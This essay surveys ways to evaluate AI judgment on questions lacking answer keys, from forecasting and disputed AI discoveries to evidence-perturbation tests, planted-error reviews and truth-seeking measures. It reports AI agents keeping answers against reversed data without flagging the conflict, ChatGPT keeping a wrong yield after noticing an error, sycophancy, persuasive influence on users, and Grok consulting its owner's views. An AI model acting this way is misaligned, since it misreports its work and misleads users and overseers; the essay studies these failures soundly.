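A town council wants to know what will happen if it closes the well. A forecast of this can be scored only if the council closes the well, and even then nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year before its November 2026 publication, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" than on ordinary forecasts. Experts interviewed for the essay thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on these conditional questions.

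An experiment can test directly whether wells are causing an outbreak. If several towns have suspect wells, officials can close half of the wells at random and compare the number of new cases in towns with closed and open wells. The comparison matters because an outbreak may fade by itself, so a forecaster could correctly predict that cases will fall while being wrong about the cause.

AI systems now propose hypotheses and designs for laboratories to test. Teams of agents have designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that researchers then validated experimentally, as Zhang and Li note in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026). To judge how well a system chooses ideas, researchers need its hit rate, the share of all tested ideas that worked. Suppose 5% of the candidates in a group are interesting. Then 20 candidates chosen at random would include at least one interesting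 one 64% of the time, so a laboratory that published only its successes could make random choice look like skill. In a fair trial, staff would test the AI's choices alongside experts' choices and some random ones, without knowing how each was chosen, and would publish the failures too.

### A discovery with a disputed origin

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, a row of short DNA repeats sat beside two genes, one for an enzyme and one for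 an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

The enzyme was already known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that Anthropic claims key features of the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein, had not been recognised before. Nobody yet knows what the system does. Early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

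Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. He said his team had shared its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That doesn't establish that the team's research reached the agents. To settle this, investigators would need records of what the agents could read and what Anthropic had trained the model on, or they would need to repeat the search with a version of the model from before the team shared its research.

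Anyone can look for the repeats in the DNA sequences, so whether they exist doesn't depend on who saw them first. But the origin of the idea still matters. The Copenhagen work is separate support for the finding if the agents worked independently of it, but adds little if they drew on it. A system that found the pattern unaided is also more likely to find the next one than a system that repeated what a user had told it.

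### Changing the evidence

To test whether an answer came from the data, Zhang and Li edit the data so that the right answer changes, and see whether the system's answer changes too. This test doesn't require knowing what the system has read.

A single run can't show whether an agent's answer depends on the data, however carefully a judge reads it. Two agents could write the same analysis and give the same answer on the original data, even if only one of them would change its answer when the data changed. In one run, the researchers deleted from the data the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, then asked the agent to name that gene. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and named it anyway because it was the only option left. The answer received full marks on the benchmark.

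Their main test uses 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. Each question comes with the original data and three edited versions:

- a harmless edit, such as shuffling the cells, which should leave the answer unchanged;
- a version without the decisive evidence, which should make the agent change its answer or report that the data can't settle the question;
- a reversed version, in which the data support a different option.

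A correct answer counts as evidence-grounded only if the agent also responds properly to the missing and the reversed evidence. Each agent attempted every question three times:

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 33% |
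| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 35% |

The least accurate model did best on the stricter measure, partly because it often changed its answer without explanation when the evidence disappeared. The harmless edits made almost no difference, so the agents weren't just answering erratically.

When the evidence pointed the other way, the Claude agents followed it in only 61% of runs. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, but would say so. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. A large part of the explanation seems to be that the agents often relied on what they already knew about the genes. When the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about particular genes, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents now followed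 reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, so they could analyse the data well enough.

Judge models made the problem worse. When they graded against the original answer key, they nearly always gave a lower score to a run that followed the reversed data than to one that ignored the data. Telling the judges to grade whether the answer followed the evidence largely corrected this.

The study is small because only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions could be settled from the supplied data by a simple statistic, and the researchers had to drop four of those because the data didn't support the official answer. The multiple-choice format also pushes agents to pick an answer. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit some agents got for answers whose supporting evidence was missing.

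### Reports with planted errors

Someone who wants an AI system to review laboratory work can run a similar check. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) gave the free version of ChatGPT a sound student report on making adipic acid and five versions of it that each contained a planted error. The sound report is as important as the others, because a reviewer that objected to everything would catch every planted error.

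In each conversation, Lavinda first asked for a routine evaluation, then said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check. ChatGPT caught three of the five errors at first and all five after the remark about the assistant. That remark contained no chemistry, so ChatGPT could evidently have found the other two errors in the routine evaluation. The remark also led ChatGPT to raise unfounded doubts about the sound report.

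One planted error changed 2.75 millilitres of an ingredient to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted the volume, adjusted the calculation to fit it and reported a plausible yield of 51.2%. After noticing the mistake, it kept the same yield, although the corrected yield was about 55.5%. Tests should therefore score finding an error separately from repairing it.

This exploratory study consisted of six conversations about one reaction, each run once with an unidentified model, and a single author graded the answers knowing which reports were faulty. The counts are almost no evidence of how often AI systems miss errors. But the method is easy to copy, and a laboratory could try it on its own reports before trusting a system's reviews.

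### Theories that make the same prediction

Even a properly controlled experiment supports every theory that predicted its result, in proportion to how strongly each one predicted it. Suppose officials are weighing three explanations of the outbreak. They close the well, rule out a natural decline by comparing other towns, and see the cases stop:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of this result | Probability after |
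|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium in the well | 60% | 95% | 66% |
| A chemical in the well | 30% | 95% | 33% |
| Food from the stall | 10% | 10% | 1% |

The result nearly rules out the food stall, but the bacterium is still twice as likely as the chemical. Closing more wells wouldn't change that, because both explanations predict the same result. Philosophers call this underdetermination. The officials need a test for which the two explanations predict different results, such as a laboratory culture of the water.

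No one can choose such a test for explanations that nobody has thought of, and the table gives those explanations no probability. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the oddity without one. Nobody had thought of Einstein's theory in 1846, but the discovery of Neptune supported it about as well as Newton's, because the two theories predict almost the same orbit for Uranus.

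## What evidence is there for questions with no answer key?

Suppose the town can afford either a new water main or a clinic. A forecaster estimates that over the next decade the main would save ten lives, mostly of people over 70, and the clinic would save eight, mostly of children. Comparisons with similar towns could later test those estimates, but not whether the town should put saving more people ahead of saving younger ones. Questions of long-range strategy are hard to check for a different reason. There may well be a fact about whether a treaty signed this year will prevent a war in 2090, but nobody can know it before deciding whether to sign.

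People's most trusted methods for settling disputes tend to work on questions where mistakes show up quickly. *Truthful AI* suggests that bodies judging AI statements could copy Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets, because it is hard for any one group to capture many scattered contributors. But programmers soon find out whether their code runs, and a market on next month's election settles next month. No such event will settle why one group of people earns less than another, either for a prediction market or for Wikipedia's editors. Some academic fields seem to make progress on complex questions with slow feedback. Critics accuse academics of political bias too, though, and it is hard to measure how much any bias distorts their conclusions.

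Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, thinks philosophy is especially hard to check. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) he describes it as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. A proof can end a mathematical debate, perhaps after a round or two of repairs, but possibly no fixed number of rounds would settle every philosophical debate. Dai compares philosophy to a machine that can keep changing its printed answer, and that solves a problem if it eventually settles on the right one. This is convergence in the limit, so nobody watching the machine can tell whether its current answer is final.

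Developers could train a model to imitate human philosophers, but Dai sees no good way to check that it would reach the same answers they would. Philosophers propose arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both. A model might learn to evaluate arguments from examples, but there are few examples of people proposing new ideas, and the gradual changes happen inside people's heads. A reader suggested testing such models against human reasoning that the models had not seen. Dai replied that the models might still fail on whole classes of problem that nobody would test, because nobody has yet realised they exist.

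Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes in *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) how the lack of an answer key affects developers of tools that help users work out what is true. Developers can score a forecasting tool against events, but to improve a tool that clarifies concepts, they have to distinguish explanations that clarify from those that only feel satisfying, and people are poor judges of that in the moment. Forethought expects developers to get fairly useful tools anyway by relying on existing models' generally sensible judgments, but it expects the lack of ground truth to matter more when they try to make a tool excellent.

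Human judgment could supply the missing signal, but it becomes relatively more expensive as AI does more of the development work. If developers use AI judgments instead, they face a regress, because the errors of the first systems may shrink or grow as each generation trains the next. Suppose every generation of judges corrects a share c of the mistakes it inherits and adds new mistakes on a share a of all questions. Then

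next error rate = (1 − c) × present error rate + a

and the error rate approaches a/c. If the first judges are wrong on 20% of questions, and each generation corrects half of the old mistakes and adds new ones on 2% of questions, the error rate falls to 12%, then 8%, then 6%, and approaches 4%. If each generation corrects only a twentieth of the old mistakes, the error rate instead rises towards 40%. In both cases every generation can truthfully report that it has corrected some of its predecessor's mistakes. Finding out which case applies takes labels.

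### Trusting a system because it is right elsewhere

People seem to know things that they can't check directly. *Can AI do philosophy?*, by the blogger Matthew Adelstein (who writes as Bentham's Bulldog), gives the example that stars go on existing after they have receded beyond the visible universe. Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, which turned out to extend to questions they weren't selected for answering correctly, such as those about distant stars or philosophy. A powerful AI system might acquire a similar ability from training on questions that people can check.

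The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to use this, which Bentham's Bulldog considers arguably the most promising plan. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when their results are counterintuitive. The developers would test the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the system that does best, or several of the best, the questions whose answers can't be checked.

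Nobody can run this experiment yet, but researchers have tested smaller versions of the idea. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as good as GPT-2, to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between its weak supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, so it didn't simply copy the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if the supervisor were right 60% of the time and the correctly trained model 90%, recovering half the gap would mean being right 75% of the time. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task most like a question of judgment.

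Peter Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. For example, training on primary-school science helped with college science almost as much as training on college science did. Both studies used models that are now old, and both had answer keys for the hard questions, which the researchers needed to measure success. They show that training can carry over to harder questions of a familiar kind, but going from physics to ethics is a bigger step.

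Later work on transfer between kinds of question is less encouraging. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay from a research fellowship run by Anthropic, compares accuracy in forecasting with accuracy in reviewing research papers. The researchers gave about ten models a range of system prompts, which are standing instructions given before a conversation. Prompts that made the models better forecasters did not, on average, make them better reviewers (the correlation was zero).

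That matters for Shulman's plan because the correlation determines how much of a system's lead in forecasting carries over to reviewing. At a correlation of 0.5, the best forecaster would on average keep half of its lead over the other systems, relative to the spread of their scores. At zero, it would on average review no better than a system picked at random. But the essay's result compares prompts, whose average Brier scores for forecasting ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235, while the models' scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.27. Chance can easily hide a correlation among prompts that differ so little, so models that forecast well may still review well.

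A larger difficulty is that two AI systems with different constitutions could do equally well in mathematics, science and forecasting, even though one would sacrifice one person to save five and the other would not. Their records would then give no reason to prefer either. The case of stars beyond the horizon is different, because a single theory of matter covers both visible and invisible stars, and a theory on which stars vanish at the horizon would have to add a special rule. No tested theory connects good forecasting to the right view about sacrificing people. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that being right about ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and that success in other fields might not supply them.

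A good record on checkable questions can still rule out some bad reasoning. People often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. A forecaster with this habit would give similar damage estimates for a flood in one town and a flood in a hundred, and would soon score badly. If training removed this habit in general, the system's moral judgments would have one less source of error. A good record is therefore a reason to prefer one system to another with a bad record, but it doesn't establish that the system's moral judgments are correct.

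### Judging the reasoning instead of the answer

Teachers often grade a philosophy essay without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Bentham's Bulldog bases a second plan, an "escalating ladder", on this practice. Human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. Those systems then grade the next generation. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and that each generation of AI systems can too.

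Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that the ability to recognise better work may run out at some level. He also accepts that the best possible Kantian and the best possible utilitarian might reason equally well, in which case they would get equal grades for incompatible conclusions. He proposes training several separate ladders and trusting them where they agree. But elsewhere in the essay he expects AI systems to pick up human intuitions from human text, which he counts in their favour. If they all do, their agreement may show only that they learned from the same people.

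*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* attempts to measure the process directly. It calls a model truth-seeking if the model can use reasoning to challenge beliefs it absorbed in training. Suppose a model trained on church texts had existed in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The model could honestly reject the theory because the Pope did. A truth-seeking model would compare the theory's predictions with astronomical observations.

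Because a positive definition is hard to turn into a test, the essay lists seven ways of failing to seek the truth:

| Failure | How the researchers tried to measure it |
|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | A judge model's rating |
| Avoiding offence when the evidence points somewhere awkward | A judge model's rating |
| Repeating common wisdom | A judge model's rating |
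| Confirmation bias | Whether a starting belief predicts how it will change (the martingale property) |
| Sycophantic reasoning | Loss of accuracy when a user favours a false answer that is easier to justify |
| Inconsistent beliefs | How well another model predicts an answer from the same model's other answers (mutual predictability) |
| Vagueness | Whether an answer helps another model predict the results of web searches |

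The judge model rated answers to difficult conceptual questions after being given three examples labelled by people. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. Experts may agree with one another about as closely. The essay compares this figure with the correlation between two panels that reviewed the same papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. It prints the panels' correlation as 5.8, which is impossible and presumably means 0.58. The essay also warns that the judge's ratings may stop matching human ratings once developers train models to score well on them.

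The consistency measure correlated strongly with a model's place in the LMArena ranking, which the essay uses as a gold standard. But that ranking is based on which answers users vote for, so the correlation is better evidence that consistent models are popular than that they are right. Large base models were the best judges of consistency. The essay suggests this is because their training aims at truth, while later training aims at what people prefer. That explanation is odd, because the essay's own standard of success is based on what people prefer. The measure of vagueness failed. Different predictor models disagreed with each other, and the results did not correlate with the ranking.

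Training a model to avoid one truth-seeking failure was useless or made the other measures worse about half the time. Only two cases showed clear transfer, each within a single subject area. On conceptual questions, training for consistency reduced hidden confusion, and in forecasting, training for accuracy improved consistency. If truth-seeking were one general skill, training against one failure should have helped with the others, and the researchers conclude that the term covers a cluster of different things. They recommend using several measures together and describe their study as a preliminary step that shouldn't be seen as conclusive.

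One training method did carry over to other subjects and measures. The researchers listed the considerations in a human answer and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned. If the human raised five points and the model covered four of them along with six of its own, it earned 0.8. Ordinary imitation would have penalised the six extra points, although some might be better than any of the human's. The model became much better at raising considerations but not obviously better at weighing them. The reward doesn't require good judgment, since a long enough list of points would also score well.

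Even a perfect measure of good reasoning would not show whether a particular conclusion is true. In 1543, Copernicus's system predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the old one did. If the Earth moved, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift over the year, but nobody could detect this shift until 1838. An impartial astronomer could therefore have rejected the theory for good reasons and been wrong. Astronomers were eventually able to discover the mistake with better telescopes.

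### What people would accept on reflection

Philosophers often test a moral view by moving back and forth between principles and judgments about cases. Someone might think it is acceptable to experiment on pigs but not on infants, and explain the difference by saying that intelligence is what matters. An adult pig may be more intelligent than a newborn baby, so the person has to change the principle or a judgment, for example by deciding that experiments on pigs are wrong too. John Rawls, who made this method famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the point where principles and judgments fit together.

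Defenders of the method argue that there is no other place to start. Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify the rules of logic in the same way, by adjusting rules and accepted inferences until they agree. This resembles the particularist's reply to the problem of the criterion, with judgments about cases in the role of the labels. But the psychologist Richard Nisbett and the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out in 1980 that some people would, even after reflection, endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. Their rules and judgments agree, but repeated coin tosses would show that they are wrong. If people can reach equilibrium on an error about coins, they can do so in ethics, where no comparable test exists to reveal the error.

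*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) nevertheless proposes a standard of this kind. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He wants AI systems to be able and disposed to do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. He calls such philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend a moral concept to a new case. He thinks capable systems will probably learn to do human-like philosophy eventually, and he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

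An AI system can test an answer by asking informed people whether they endorse it, but it can also influence what they say. Carlsmith describes a system that is trying to find out whether a way of dealing with people counts as manipulation. The system can foresee that people's answers will depend on how it describes the situation. It has to choose a description, so asking them already raises the question of what counts as manipulation. In other cases, the situation may be too complicated to explain to anyone, or there may be no time to ask.

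Training makes this worse if it rewards answers that people find helpful. Forethought warns that such training could easily produce persuasiveness instead of insight. In experiments, AI models have already moved people's political opinions further than expert debaters could. Like raters' approval, endorsement is evidence of truth only if people endorse true answers more often than false ones.

Nobody knows how often people endorse false answers to moral questions, but an experiment can give some idea. Researchers could randomly divide informed people into two groups, have the same system argue for one answer to the first group and the opposite answer to the second, and give both groups time to read criticism. If each group endorses the answer the system argued for, endorsement is very weak evidence that an answer is true. If both groups endorse the same answer, the system's persuasion alone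 doesn't explain their agreement. They may still share a prejudice, as nearly everyone has at times about slavery or the status of women.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers independent of what anyone thinks. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. At most 62% of them are right about this, which limits what an AI system can gain from copying experts' conclusions, though it can still learn from their arguments.

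If moral truths are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection, then moral questions have a ground truth. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this would make ethics easier for AI, since what people would care about in other circumstances can be verified. This is true of some circumstances. For example, a system could predict what a randomly chosen panel of citizens will conclude about the clinic and the water main after a month of study, and the organisers could compare the prediction with the result. But nobody can run a thousand years of reflection, or confirm that the conditions were ideal. And if panels that hear the same arguments in different orders reach lasting but opposite conclusions, there may be no single answer to predict.

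This wouldn't help with every question. Bentham's Bulldog points out that whether God exists and whether the passage of time is real don't depend on human attitudes. A permanent disagreement about such questions could mean that there is a fact nobody can discover, or that the two sides are using words differently. More evidence about what people believe can't distinguish these possibilities.

Evaluators can at least avoid inventing agreement among raters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers usually force each human rater to pick one option, then treat the combined result as correct. Suppose 100 people rate whether a comment is toxic. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, thirty think only "no" is, and forty would accept either. If the forty all pick "no" when forced to choose, the official label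 is "no" by 70 to 30. If they all pick "yes", the label is "yes" by the same margin, even though everyone's opinion is the same in both cases.

Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every option they consider reasonable. They used five commercial models to judge the toxicity of online comments, and found that the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Their method gives a better record of what people think, including where they are undecided. It still measures a judge by its match with human opinion, so it can't show which side of a principled disagreement is right.

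An AI system can also be right about much of a dispute that it can't settle. *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge* gives examples of claims about the strengths and weaknesses of theories. Presentism, the view that only the present exists, fits how people experience time, but its defenders have trouble explaining what makes statements about the past true. Others are conditional claims that if one theory holds, another can't. Experts who disagree about presentism may well agree on these points, and they can check whether a system represents the points fairly, misses a well-known objection or draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. They could also plant such errors and count how many the system finds. Doing well would show that the system understands the dispute, and people could use it to find mistakes in their own views. However, its opinion about presentism would still need separate support.

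### What official demands for truth-seeking accept as evidence

Governments and companies have begun to promise or demand truth-seeking AI before there is a way to measure it. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, says it aims to build maximally truth-seeking AI. In May 2025 its Grok chatbot began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and started publishing its prompts so that outsiders could inspect them. In one published prompt, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

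Two months later, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it had looked for the views of its company and its owner. xAI then instructed the model to base its answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The instruction is public, but to find out whether Grok follows it, researchers would have to vary what Musk appears to believe and check whether Grok's answers change to match. xAI's model card for Grok 4, a document describing the model and its tests, reports results on honesty, sycophancy and political bias. The honesty test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise states, so a model with firm but false beliefs could pass.

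President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, required truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality" of the language models that federal agencies buy. It required the White House budget office to take technical limitations into account. It also let vendors meet its transparency requirement on ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents.

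The budget office's December 2025 memorandum turned this into a list of things for agencies to request, including the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar description, user guidance and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that want more can ask about training, system prompts and bias tests. These tests often compare a model's answers to matching requests from opposite political sides, so a model can pass by treating a true claim and a false one with equal respect. Anthropic published one in November 2025 that grades, among other things, whether both sides get equally thorough help.

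These documents can help a buyer by revealing that a vendor told its model to favour a party. On a contested question, though, the complaints channel is the only item on the basic list that deals with particular answers, and a complaint shows that a user disagreed. If one user reports an answer as too favourable to a policy and another reports it as too hostile, an official still has to decide who is right.
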